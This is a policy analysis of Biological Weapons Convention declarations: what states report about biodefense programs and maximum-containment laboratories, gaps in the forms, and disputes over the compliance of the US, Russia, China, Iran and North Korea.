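In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed germ bomb because it feared that someone was selling the design abroad. In Bacchus, Pentagon specialists assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. Both teams used simulants, harmless substances that behave like the real agents. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in 1997, to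 find out whether the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving would protect against it. The agency was still waiting for final approval when the article appeared.

None of the three had appeared in the annual US declarations. The omission is easiest to excuse for the new anthrax strain, because a declaration covers the previous calendar year and the experiment had not yet taken place. Clear Vision and Bacchus, however, had both ended by then.

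American officials said all three projects were fully consistent with the treaty, arguing that they served a protective purpose, which Article I permits. They also stressed that the CIA's model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

This argument is stronger for some of the projects than for others. Bacchus involved no dangerous microbe, and its equipment was sold openly. Jefferson would have involved one, but testing a vaccine against a strain that already exists elsewhere is close to a standard example of protective work, provided that the quantities stay small. Clear Vision is more doubtful, because Article I makes an exception for protective purposes in its clause on microbes and toxins but not in its clause on weapons, which bans any designed for hostile use. Officials could answer that the CIA designed its model for measurement and never meant to use it. But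 the agency copied a device whose original designers intended it for hostile use. The project began under the Clinton administration, and some members of that administration worried that it broke the treaty.

Critics were also troubled by how the projects looked together. The United States had secretly built a germ factory and a model of a germ bomb, and was preparing to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. These are main steps in building a biological arsenal. Some American officials conceded that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. The United States could say that its purpose was different, but it had given up the chance to say so before anyone was suspicious. Because it had kept the projects secret until a newspaper exposed them, the explanation sounded like an excuse.

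The officials' legal defense also made the missing declarations harder to justify. If the projects were lawful because they were defensive research, they were the kind of work that states had agreed in 1991 to report. A lawyer could still argue that they didn't have to be declared. States summarize only the "principal" activities of a program, and a government might consider a small project too minor to mention. A large contractor might devote too little of its resources to the work to need its own sheet. A government might also classify the work as intelligence gathering and leave it out of its biodefense program, but that would weaken its claim that the work was protective. None of these readings fits the form's purpose well, because a small secret project involving a bomb will alarm other countries more than a large vaccine program.

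A line about the projects in the American declaration would have informed the governments that might otherwise suspect a violation, but not the public. In January 2001 Peter Hain, a minister at the British Foreign Office, told Parliament that governments shared the declarations only with one another, and that Britain had no agreement to publish them.

The argument continued over the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a government laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, the laboratory's mission includes understanding present and future biological threats, assessing the country's vulnerabilities and analyzing evidence from biological crimes, and its estimated construction cost was $141 million. A center of this kind needs a facility sheet under any reading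 of "substantial proportion", so its existence is easy to declare, but the work done there is more contentious.

The threats under consideration included advanced agents that someone might synthesize from scratch, according to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019). Studying such an agent on paper creates no new danger, but testing how it behaves may require making it. The same paper reports a debate over whether the United States should do such work in secret. Many biodefense specialists questioned whether the country was complying with the treaty, and other countries might copy its example. If one state may create a new pathogen to study defenses against it, every other state can claim the same right, and each new pathogen gives other states another threat to study.

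### Whether declaring defenses exposes weaknesses

Governments have good reason to keep some biodefense work secret. A state that lists the pathogens its laboratories study also hints at those they neglect. If its declaration omits a toxin, an attacker might conclude that the country has no detector or treatment for it. Addresses and staff numbers could help a thief or saboteur. Threat assessment is even more sensitive because its purpose is to find gaps in a country's defenses. American officials also cited the need for this kind of secrecy as one reason for resisting a stronger treaty.

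States declare what programs they have, but an attacker would need to know how well the defenses work. Germany disclosed that the Munich institute was working on rapid detection of the tularemia bacterium, but not how small a quantity the test could detect, how long it took, how often it failed or which army units had it. Part 2 has no questions about these details. It also covers only research and development, so a country need not declare the vaccines it has stockpiled or the detectors it has deployed. An attacker who noticed that a pathogen was missing from the declaration would not know whether the country had no defense against it or had bought a good drug years ago and stopped doing research.

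This reply is convincing for budgets, floor areas, staff numbers and organization charts, but less so for the list of microbes and toxins, because an attacker could learn something from a gap in it. A state can reduce that risk by naming broad groups, as Germany did with most of its viruses. But this also makes the list less useful to honest readers, who can no longer tell whether the laboratory studies a dangerous virus or a mild relative of it.

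The United States files one declaration for the public and another for states parties only. This arrangement keeps details from terrorists and the press, but the main rivals of the United States, Russia and China, belong to the treaty and can read the restricted version. The United States therefore has to leave any project it wants to hide from them out of both versions.

The wish for secrecy is easiest to understand with Clear Vision. Declaring a replica of a Soviet bomb would have revealed that the CIA had obtained the design, and perhaps helped Moscow work out how. There was less excuse for keeping Bacchus secret. Announcing the factory while the team was still buying equipment could have spoiled the test, but declaring it after the project ended would not have. In Jefferson's case, the Russian scientists had already published results showing that a vaccine might fail against the altered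 strain. Declaring the experiment would have shown that the Pentagon took that possibility seriously, and the Pentagon could still have kept the outcome secret.

Even for Clear Vision, the United States could have reported that it was using harmless simulants to study how foreign munitions spread biological agents, without naming the country or the design. Other governments would probably have questioned this, and some would not have believed the answers. But they could have discussed it privately with the US government years before they read in a newspaper that the CIA had built a model of a germ bomb.

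## Declaring maximum-containment laboratories

Part 1 of Form A covers maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories, whatever their purpose, including army laboratories and public-health institutes that diagnose Ebola. If a laboratory is part of the biodefense program, the state gives only its name in Part 1 and puts the details on the defense sheet.

Governments can declare a laboratory's containment more easily than its purpose, because they can report whether it has airlocks and filtered exhaust air without explaining their intentions. But regulators devised the containment levels to prevent accidents, and other governments also want to know whether the laboratory's work should worry them.

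### The entry for each laboratory

For each facility with maximum-containment rooms, the state gives the name, the public or private organization responsible, and the location and postal address. It lists the sources of funding and notes whether the defense ministry pays for all or part of the work. It also gives the number of containment units, the size of each in square meters, and a general description of the work, including the types of microbes or toxins.

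A state discloses much less about a civilian BSL-4 laboratory than about a defense facility. The civilian entry has no staff numbers, budget figures or list of publications. Its line on defense funding is still valuable. A university laboratory that gets a tenth of its money from the army might not devote a "substantial proportion" of its resources to biodefense, so the state might never file a defense sheet for it. If the laboratory has BSL-4 rooms and the army funds work in them, the state should disclose the connection in Part 1.

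The agreement behind the form covers more laboratories than the form does. In the text that UNODA reproduces, states agreed to exchange data on laboratories that meet very high safety standards "or specialize in permitted biological activities directly related to the Convention". A level 3 laboratory devoted to anthrax vaccines would fit the second category. However, the instructions that follow call for data only on maximum-containment facilities, and the form has no space for the others.

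In Part 1, only states without a BSL-4 laboratory answer questions about lower levels of containment. They tick yes or no for level 3 and, if applicable, for level 2, and can add any other information they think relevant. A country with one tuberculosis laboratory at level 3 gives the same "yes" as a country with fifty research laboratories at that level. Because the United States has BSL-4 laboratories, it need not mention any of its level 3 laboratories in Part 1, though it has nearly half of the thousands that exist worldwide.

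A country that opens its first BSL-4 laboratory can therefore stop reporting that it has level 3 laboratories. Little is lost, because a bare "yes" gave little information, but this is an odd result for a measure meant to increase openness. The questions on lower levels also cover only microbes that cause disease in people or animals, so they leave out laboratories that work on crop diseases, although the treaty also bans biological weapons against plants.

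### A manual that no longer uses the levels

For its standard of maximum containment, the form refers officials to the "latest edition" of the World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual, to a manual from the World Organisation for Animal Health, or to equivalent international guidelines. Changing the forms takes a consensus of the states parties, so citing a standard that experts would keep up to date made sense. When states last revised the forms, in 2011, the latest edition of the WHO manual was the third, from 2004, which sorted laboratories into numbered levels.

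WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) moved away from fixed levels. Earlier editions had also sorted microbes into risk groups, and many readers came to believe that a microbe's group determined the laboratory level it needed. WHO now emphasizes that the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. For example, a sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory workers until they come into contact with the blood.

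The fourth edition instead has core requirements for every laboratory and two further sets of precautions. A laboratory adds "heightened control measures" when its own risk assessment shows they are needed, and "maximum containment measures" are for work with the most serious potential consequences. The heightened measures cover the topics that WHO used to treat under both BSL-2 and BSL-3, according to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* by ABSA, a professional association for biosafety specialists.

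The main part of the declaration still mostly works after this change. WHO still describes maximum-containment laboratories and notes that it used to call them BSL-4, and the form gives BSL-4 as an example of what it covers. But the standard is now less exact, because WHO gives only a basic introduction to these laboratories, bases their design features on the risk assessment, and refers readers to national guidance for more. Two governments could therefore apply the manual honestly and disagree about whether the same building qualifies.

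The questions about lower levels have a bigger problem, because officials must answer separately for BSL-3 and BSL-2 "in accordance with" a manual that no longer distinguishes them. They may use other internationally accepted guidelines instead, and most officials probably follow the rules they know from home, which differ between countries. European Union rules class HIV among the microbes best handled at level 3, while American guidelines put it in a lower group. Form B has a similar problem, because it gives special importance to outbreaks that may involve microbes in "risk groups III or IV", as classified in the manual's latest edition, and WHO has dropped that classification.

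This is unlikely to cause much confusion soon, since laboratory staff everywhere still know roughly what "BSL-3" means. The problem will grow if countries rewrite their rules to match WHO's approach, because their officials will have no numbered levels to report.

### Most BSL-4 laboratories do public-health work

In Part 1, states declare containment, which is easy to observe, as a proxy for whether a laboratory gives other governments reason to worry. A good proxy would pick out most of the laboratories that do and leave out most of the rest. The best evidence on whether BSL-4 does this comes from Global BioLabs, a project run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University.

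King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 69 known BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries as of early 2023, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The total had been 59 two years earlier and 25 about a decade before (The Japan Times, 2023). The Global BioLabs researchers trace the growth to the anthrax letters of 2001, the SARS outbreak of 2003 and then COVID-19. After the pandemic began, nine countries announced plans for 12 more BSL-4 laboratories, and five of those countries would be building their first.

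The researchers also collected data on 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+" or "BSL-3 enhanced". These are level 3 laboratories with extra precautions for riskier work, such as filters on the exhaust air or a compulsory shower on the way out.

| | BSL-4 | BSL-3+ |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories counted | 69 | 57 |
| Operating | 51 | 55 |
| Government public-health laboratories | 41 of 66 | 25 of 57 |
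| University laboratories | 10 of 66 | 25 of 57 |
| Defense laboratories | 13 of 66 | 3 of 57 |
| Private laboratories | 2 of 66 | 4 of 57 |
| In or near population centers | 46 of 62 | 46 of 57 |
| Covered by Form A, part 1 | Yes, once operating | No |

The BSL-4 figures for ownership and location leave out laboratories with missing data. A laboratory counts as being in a population center if more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles of it.

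Only about one in five BSL-4 laboratories is a defense laboratory, so having one is not a reliable sign of military interest. Even the 13 defense laboratories are weak evidence of anything unlawful, because the treaty permits defense work. Many BSL-4 laboratories are also small. Of the 46 whose size the researchers could establish, 22 had less than 200 square meters of floor space, about the area of a singles tennis court, and only nine had more than 1,000.

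A BSL-4 laboratory is a better sign of a different danger, the escape of a virus. Given the viruses such a laboratory usually handles, an escape could be very serious whatever the purpose of the work.

### Dangerous research at lower levels

The BSL-4 category also excludes much of the work that worries people most. A state could pursue a traditional biological weapon, such as anthrax, without any BSL-4 rooms. Some of the most disputed civilian research of recent decades could also be done without them.

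In 2011 the public learned that two research teams, one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes health authorities should watch for. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape or that someone might use the published results to cause harm. Advisers to the US government at first recommended that the journals leave out key details, and influenza researchers suspended such experiments for about a year. Both teams published their papers in 2012.

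Both teams worked in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories. Because the United States has several BSL-4 laboratories, it had no reason to mention the Wisconsin laboratory in Part 1.

The form covers civilian BSL-4 laboratories, most of which are open and peaceful, so the fact that the bird flu experiments were open, civilian and intended for publication is a weak reason to leave them out. If BSL-4 laboratories are included because an accident there could harm other countries, the same reason applies to an altered influenza virus at level 3. The bird flu experiments were not a rare exception. According to King's College London, highly dangerous bird flu viruses are the most common pathogens in BSL-3+ laboratories, and scientists have also used such laboratories to study a reconstructed version of the 1918 pandemic virus.

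Animal-health laboratories add to the problem. About a quarter of the BSL-3+ laboratories deal exclusively with animal disease, and many more veterinary laboratories operate at ordinary levels of containment. Sims, Goshu Muluneh and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping Veterinary Microbiology Laboratories in the World for Enhanced Infectious Disease Surveillance* that accidents at veterinary laboratories have affected thousands of people, and that missing data on where these laboratories are and which pathogens they handle make such accidents harder to detect.

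Governments could add BSL-3+ laboratories to the form, but they would first need to agree on what the term means. There is no international guidance on it, and national documents recommend different precautions. The 57 laboratories in the Global BioLabs count chose the label themselves. Without an agreed definition, a state could avoid declaring a laboratory by calling it BSL-3 instead.

### Comparing the declarations with an independent count

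A government could check the declarations against the Global BioLabs map. Outside researchers cannot tell how many of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories appear in the declarations, because most declarations are closed to the public and there appears to be no published total of declared laboratories.

The task would be manageable for other governments, which can read the restricted declarations. They would have to check fewer than 30 countries, and the map would give them each laboratory's location. The relevant figure is 51 laboratories, not the more widely quoted 69, because a state has nothing to report until it has a maximum-containment laboratory. The count is more than three years old, so some of the 18 laboratories then planned or under construction may have opened since.

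A laboratory could be missing from a state's declarations for reasons other than concealment. The state might have sent no declaration that year, or ticked "nothing new to declare" and left the details in an older document. It might have described the laboratory under biodefense. It might also define maximum containment more strictly than the researchers did, since standards vary between countries. Totals could differ because the form has one entry per facility, and a single facility can contain several containment units. Researchers should therefore compare the lists laboratory by laboratory and ask the state about any that seem to be missing.

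The researchers' method limits what the comparison could prove. They started from earlier lists, searched institutes' websites and the scientific literature, contacted the laboratories to confirm the details, and had an international group of experts review the results. This works well for an institute that publishes research and responds to inquiries. A secret laboratory would probably be missing from both the researchers' list and its government's declaration, so the two could match perfectly even if both were incomplete.

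Still, when the map appeared in 2021, it was the first published central list of the world's maximum-containment laboratories, according to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity*. More than thirty years of declarations had not produced one. The map's website usually drew nearly 2,000 visits a month, but it had more than 30,000 in March 2022, when Russia was making unfounded claims about laboratories in Ukraine.

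### Safety equipment and safety performance

Part 1 gives some information about a laboratory's safety equipment (its airlocks, sealed cabinets, filters and pressurized suits), since a state that declares a BSL-4 laboratory is claiming that the laboratory has the features required at that level. Part 1 has no questions about accidents, near misses, inspection results or staff training, which would help show how well people there actually prevent infections and escapes.

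Two laboratories with very different safety practices could have entries on the form that are identical apart from names and addresses. For example, both might belong to health ministries, measure 150 square meters, and study Lassa virus. At one, new staff train for months under supervision, inspectors visit regularly, and people report a torn glove the same day. At the other, staff skip the training when they are busy and keep quiet about small accidents.

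WHO concludes that the best-designed laboratory "is only as good as its least competent worker". It cites a review of recent cases in which most laboratory infections resulted from human factors rather than engineering faults. The factors behind known and possible exposures include missing or misused protective clothing, needle injuries, poor training, a lack of written procedures, and risk assessments that staff had done badly or ignored.

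Governments should already have much of the missing information. WHO's guidance for maximum containment forbids working alone, calls for a way to watch and record what staff are doing, and requires strict supervision of new staff until they are competent. It also says national regulators may inspect these laboratories often. A health ministry that follows this guidance will therefore have training records, and probably inspection reports, that it could summarize for other states.

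A laboratory that reports ten minor accidents a year may be safer than one that reports none, because its staff may be better at noticing mistakes and less afraid to admit them. If governments compared accident counts without considering this, they would give laboratories a reason to stop reporting accidents. Inspection reports could help a thief by describing weaknesses in security. A state could avoid both problems by reporting how often inspectors visit, whether staff have completed their training, and whether the laboratory has corrected the faults inspectors found.

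Two other forms touch on safety. Form E has yes-or-no boxes for whether a country has rules on biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse), and whether it amended them in the past year. Guidelines count as rules, which is reasonable because many countries rely on them. In the United States, for instance, federal agencies have issued guidelines to help biomedical laboratories reduce these risks, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. But a country would tick "yes" whether everyone follows its guidelines or nobody reads them.

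The declarations come closest to recording accidents in Form B's clause on outbreaks near laboratories covered by Form A. However, an escape belongs on the form only if it makes people or animals ill in a pattern that officials recognize as abnormal. A worker who caught a virus, went into isolation and recovered without infecting anyone else might never appear. The clause also leaves out most civilian level 3 laboratories, because Form A does not cover them individually.

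Outside researchers have tried to judge how good national rules are, not only whether they exist. George Mason University (2021) reported that only a quarter of countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored well on indicators of good practice in biosafety and biosecurity. Two years later, the Global BioLabs researchers found that national rules were much stronger on biosafety than on biosecurity. Just one of the 27 countries had comprehensive legislation to oversee research that could be misused. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the Global BioLabs report, said that many of the Asian countries quickly adding laboratories score poorly on managing biological risks (King's College London, *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity*, 2023).

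These scores are more informative than the boxes on Form E, but the 2023 scores are based on national legislation, so they too are poor evidence of how individual laboratories perform. A country may fail to enforce excellent laws, and a careful laboratory director may do far more than a weak law requires.

A declaration under Part 1 is therefore more useful for locating a hazard than for judging how safely people manage it. An official in a neighboring country can learn that a laboratory near the border handles Marburg virus, which would be useful if cases appeared nearby. The term "maximum containment" tells the official how much protection the work needs, but not whether the laboratory provides it every day.

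### The case for declaring these laboratories anyway

The best argument for keeping BSL-4 as the criterion is that states could hardly declare everything that matters. In an online discussion hosted by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011), one participant observed that monitoring all biotechnology in even one country would be impossible, and called for a clearer idea of which activities are relevant. BSL-4 is a simple dividing line, though not an ideal one. If the form required a separate entry for every BSL-3 laboratory, the United States would have to describe well over a thousand, and smaller countries that already struggle with the paperwork might give up.

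BSL-4 laboratories also suit this kind of reporting because they are few, expensive and hard to move. Governments often announce them years before they open. A ministry has to pay for construction, local people may object, and scientists who work there usually want to publish. Because outsiders can learn about most of these laboratories in other ways, a government that left one off its declaration would run a real risk of another state noticing. The risk would be much lower if it left out a small BSL-3 project.

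This makes Part 1 a fair test of whether a government reports carefully. If it lists every known BSL-4 laboratory, with the right address and a plausible description of the work, its officials have at least collected the facts. If it omits a laboratory that has its own website, other states have reason to doubt the parts of the declaration they cannot check. A correct list is weaker evidence of candor, because a government with something to hide loses nothing by declaring a laboratory that is already public knowledge.

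Declaring a laboratory is useful even when its existence is publicly known. Its website may give the address and research topics but leave out the defense ministry's share of the funding or the exact size of the containment units. When a government enters these details on the form, it commits itself to an official account that other states can compare with later declarations and with information from other sources.

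## False, partial and unchecked declarations

A state can mislead readers of its declaration by writing something untrue, leaving something out, or covering everything in terms too vague to use. Governments sometimes do each of these on purpose and sometimes by accident.

Some untrue entries come from the design of the forms. The sheet for biodefense facilities has one line for total staff and another for contractors, with no explanation of whether the total includes contractors. Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla, of the Hamburg Centre for Biological Arms Control, reported in a 2006 article for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that states had handled this differently. An analyst comparing two countries' laboratories could therefore misjudge their sizes even if both countries had answered honestly. An entry that deliberately describes a weapons laboratory as a vaccine institute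 may look tidier than an honest one.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no claim to check. Some may be accidental, since an official may never have heard of a laboratory in a distant province. But the United States knew about Clear Vision and Bacchus and left them out of its declarations.

Hunger and Isla found that Spain had declared biodefense facilities without stating their funding, and that Italy had listed vaccine factories without naming the diseases, although the forms call for both. They described both countries as longtime supporters of the treaty, so carelessness is more likely than concealment. But a government with something to hide could omit the same information, and foreign readers couldn't tell the difference.

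### The Soviet declarations

According to Hunger and Isla, only eight countries submitted a declaration every year from 1987 to 2005: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain and the United States. Russia's record includes the declarations made by the Soviet Union, which was running the world's largest offensive biological weapons program at the time.

The early forms did not force Moscow to lie directly about its weapons program, because until the 1991 Review Conference they had no question about past or present military programs. Soviet officials did have to declare maximum-containment laboratories and any others that specialized in "permitted" work related to the treaty. Weapons work was by definition not permitted. Moscow could omit a weapons laboratory or list it with a peaceful purpose, and either way other governments would not learn what it was for.

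The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in January 1984, three years before the first exchange of declarations, according to the US State Department's 2025 report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. Moscow's declarations from 1987 onward did not settle the matter. Outsiders learned much of what they know from people who had worked in the program. In a 2016 paper for the National Defense University, Raymond Zilinskas describes employees of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that did much of the research. Some defected to the West, and others stayed in Russia and later published their stories or gave interviews. Zilinskas adds that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. A diplomat preparing the annual forms may have known even less, and could have signed a false declaration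 in good faith.

President Boris Yeltsin banned biological weapons work by decree in April 1992. On 27 April the newspaper *Izvestiya* concluded in a headline that the work must have been going on if Yeltsin had banned it, according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. Until then, Russian officials had denied American and British accusations that the program was still running, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* (1992). The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, told a news conference that the Soviet Union "was violating this convention" through offensive research and development. He said the activities had lasted from 1946 until March 1992, which means Russia continued them for about three months after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

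Berdennikov probably took his starting date from Form F, which states parties had adopted a year earlier and which covers past programs only from 1 January 1946. Soviet work on biological weapons began well before then.

According to a September 1992 statement republished by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia had by then submitted its own declaration to the UN. Russia also confirmed that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental lines for producing biological agents and closed its testing site. It had dissolved the defense ministry department in charge of the offensive program, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30 percent. Confirming that it had dismantled production lines and closed a test site amounts to admitting that the program had gone beyond laboratory research. The cuts are harder to interpret. If the offensive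 work had stopped, the remaining staff should all have been working on defense, but a staff total does not show who left.

### What remains in dispute

American officials said in 1992 that they were convinced of Yeltsin's sincerity. Within about a year, the State Department was raising the issue of Russia's compliance in its annual report. Disagreement has continued ever since over how fully Russia has described the Soviet program and whether the program ended.

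The State Department calls Russia's declarations since April 1992 "incomplete and misleading". It says that Russia has supplied no evidence of having dismantled key parts of its biological weapons program and has made it a crime to disclose information about the program. Berdennikov's admission was plainer than most. Several other well-known Russian statements, when read in context, admit neither an offensive program nor a breach of the treaty. Russia also declared none of three changes to its criminal law, although Form E covers legislation. It made biological weapons a crime in 1993, dropped the offense in 1996 and partly restored it in 2003.

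On the second, the department assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet program and has kept developing it. Russia says it has no stockpile and does no illegal development or production, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. From the early 1990s, joint research projects with Western countries opened many of the Soviet program's institutes to foreign scientists. But in the mid-2000s, Britain and the United States still wanted to visit and learn more about at least four military research sites, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*

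The American position has also shifted. In 2003 a State Department official told Congress that Russia still had an offensive program. In 2018 and 2019 the department said only that it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted what it inherited, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2021 the department was again asserting that Russia had an offensive program, according to a finding quoted in a measure before the US Congress. The change could reflect new intelligence or a new reading of old intelligence, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published findings.

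One recent concern is building work at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, the home of the defense ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. In Soviet times, scientists at the site studied viruses and rickettsiae (bacteria that live inside cells) and turned them into weapons. The State Department reports that renovations costing millions of dollars continued there in 2024, but its public report includes no photographs or documents to support this.

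A government improving its defenses against viruses might modernize the same buildings, so the renovations do not reveal what the institute is for. Russia could explain the work by filling in a facility sheet under Part 2 of Form A, but according to the department, it has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefense. If the renovations include new laboratory space for the biodefense program, that answer will be wrong starting in the year the space opens.

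The department also says that Russia has never declared any of its defense ministry sites. Hunger and Isla list Russia among the states that declared a biodefense program between 1992 and 2003, so Russia did acknowledge having one. To check whether it named any military sites, a reader would have to go back to the older declarations that "nothing new" refers to.

### One government's assessment of four countries

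The department's April 2025 report covers events in 2024. It assesses four countries' compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, based partly on what each country declared or failed to declare.

| Country | Its declarations, according to the US State Department | The department's finding | The country's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Annual, with "nothing new to declare" on biodefense | Has an offensive program and violates the treaty | Denies any stockpile or illegal work |
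| China | Every year since 1989, with no mention of a past offensive program | Raises concerns; may not have eliminated its past program | Complies, and never had an active program |
| Iran | Only two since 2011, both incomplete | Raises concerns; has not given up its intention to do offensive research | Has publicly denounced biological weapons |
| North Korea | One, in 1990, with nothing to report | Has an offensive program and violates the treaty | Reported nothing relevant in 1990 |

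The findings on Iran and China are milder partly because the United States defines a biological warfare program as an effort that a country's leaders have approved. The department says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered researchers to keep a weapons option open.

The dispute with China is the most clear-cut, because the two accounts cannot both be right. The State Department believes that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with early production in Beijing and Lingbao. China says it never had an active program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China joined the treaty only in November 1984, so production before then did not violate it, but Form F covers past programs whether or not they were lawful at the time. If the American account is correct, China's declarations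 have falsely omitted the program for more than three decades. The two governments discussed the subject in 2017 and 2018, but by 2022 Chinese officials had refused a meeting for the second year running, according to The Washington Times (2022).

The department also complains that China does not declare marine toxin research at institutes that the department links to military work. China might answer that this is medical research and does not need to be declared. Iran openly drew a similar distinction in earlier declarations, when it denied having a biodefense program but said that it had "carried out some defensive studies" on protection and treatment. Those studies sound like biodefense, so whether the denial was accurate depends on what Iran means by a program. The department concedes that it has trouble telling Iran's lawful work from any unlawful work, and says that complete and regular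 declarations might help.

In its single declaration, made in 1990, North Korea denied only that it had anything to declare on the original four subjects. States parties later added questions on military programs, and North Korea has made no declaration since.

These are the judgments of one government, which regards all four countries as adversaries and has left projects out of its own declarations. Much of its evidence is secret. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence, although its complaints were largely about nuclear agreements. The list of suspects has also changed. In 2005 the department named Cuba and Syria as well, according to the Arms Control Association, but neither is among the four countries in the 2025 report. Cuba was one of 26 countries that, as of 2005,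 had submitted a declaration in each of the previous five years.

### What outside readers found

Very few people have read the declarations in bulk. Hunger reviewed the data states submitted from 1987 to 2003 and published a summary in 2005. Isla focused on Form F from 1992 to 2003. Their 2006 article for UNIDIR has the fullest public figures, which are more than twenty years old.

Hunger and Isla found 23 states that declared a biodefense program between 1992 and 2003. The number of programs declared in a single year rose from 12 to 21. Ten states, including Australia, Japan and Poland, declared that they had started a program during the period. Hunger and Isla saw a real trend toward new programs, though some of the rise could have come from governments deciding to call existing work biodefense.

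Between 1994 and 2003, 22 states declared 57 maximum-containment facilities. Defense ministries paid for one of them entirely and for four in part. States declared 43 facilities in 1994 but only 32 in 2003. This drop may not mean that laboratories closed, because the number of states submitting declarations also fell, from 43 to 33. An independent count about a decade later found only 25 maximum-containment laboratories in the world. Some governments may have declared rooms that outside experts would not class as maximum containment, or the two counts may have treated shared sites differently.

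States also declared almost 300 vaccine factories, including some that made only animal vaccines, which the form does not cover. The figures for smallpox vaccine are encouraging because they followed a real change. States declared six active factories in 1992, one in 2000 and five in 2003. Governments had lost interest in the vaccine after the disease disappeared, then began stockpiling it again after the attacks of 2001.

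Declarations of past weapons programs are worse. In the Arms Control Association's *BWC 2006* (2006), Isla and Hunger wrote that states often omitted important details and some of the requested information from Form F, and sometimes contradicted open sources. Many filled in the form once and never updated it. Part of the problem is that the form does not explicitly call for states to name the microbes a past program used or the places where it operated.

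South Africa did not declare on Form F the offensive biological work of Project Coast, the secret chemical and biological warfare program it ran from 1981 to 1995. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined the program in the late 1990s, and a 300-page study in 2002 used public documents to show that its biological part included offensive as well as defensive work. A 2014 paper from the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organization, points out that this omission went without explicit recognition and asks how, if at all, Form F builds confidence. A state can apparently omit a publicly documented program and draw little comment in Geneva.

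The Russian case is a good reason to keep Form F, although one Western government told Isla and Hunger that the form was superfluous because all the activities it covers should have stopped by now. A former program leaves behind trained people, buildings and strains, and other states can better judge present work at an old weapons site if they know what was done there before.

Civil-society groups have also collected information themselves. Four organizations, from South Africa, Germany, India and the United Kingdom, created the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor* in 2008 to track activities relevant to the treaty. They published country reports, invited governments and others to correct them, and revised them each year. Unlike the Hamburg studies, which counted entries on the declaration forms, the Monitor's researchers compiled a separate account of each country. Readers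 can compare that account with the country's declaration if it is public, and can still get at least some of the same information from the Monitor if the government shared the declaration only with other states.

### Why so little analysis happens

The Implementation Support Unit's lack of a mandate to analyze declarations reflects a disagreement among governments. When Isla and Hunger interviewed officials in late 2005, several wanted the UN to stay neutral and avoid any analysis that might make a particular country look bad. Some warned that even an informal discussion of accuracy would end in accusations. Others thought each state should analyze the declarations itself, since each would be looking for different things. A significant number favored an initial analysis by the UN, partly because many states never opened the declarations.

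A clerk could list which declaration forms each state had submitted and, with a little more time, add up the declared laboratories, budgets and staff. Neither task requires judging whether a state is telling the truth. Comparing the entries with outside sources does, and it could expose a false declaration, but it is also the task most likely to offend.

Language is a more ordinary obstacle to checking declarations. Human translation would cost an estimated $1 million or so a year, which is nearly $9,000 for each of the 113 declarations made in 2024. Translating only into English would cost less, but Hunger and Isla expected political objections to favoring one language. China used to submit its declaration in both Chinese and English and then stopped. A small foreign ministry with no staff who read Chinese or Russian is therefore least able to check the declarations of China and Russia,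 two of the countries that the United States accuses.

### How far a bare statement should change anyone's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how much a government should learn from another government's declaration that all its biological work is defensive. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 states (5 percent) are secretly developing biological weapons, and that 90 percent of those 500 and 95 percent of the rest declare that their work is only defensive.

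That declaration will come from 9,025 honest states and 450 cheats, so the chance that any one of them is cheating is 450 divided by 9,475, or about 4.7 percent. A reader who already put the chance at 5 percent has learned almost nothing, because cheats are nearly as likely as honest states to make the declaration.

Suppose instead that inspectors visit all 10,000 states, catch half of the cheats and wrongly flag 2 percent of the honest states. The states with a clean result are 9,310 honest ones and 250 cheats, so even this mediocre inspection nearly halves the chance that a state with a clean result is cheating, from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. However, 190 of the 440 states that the inspectors flag are innocent.

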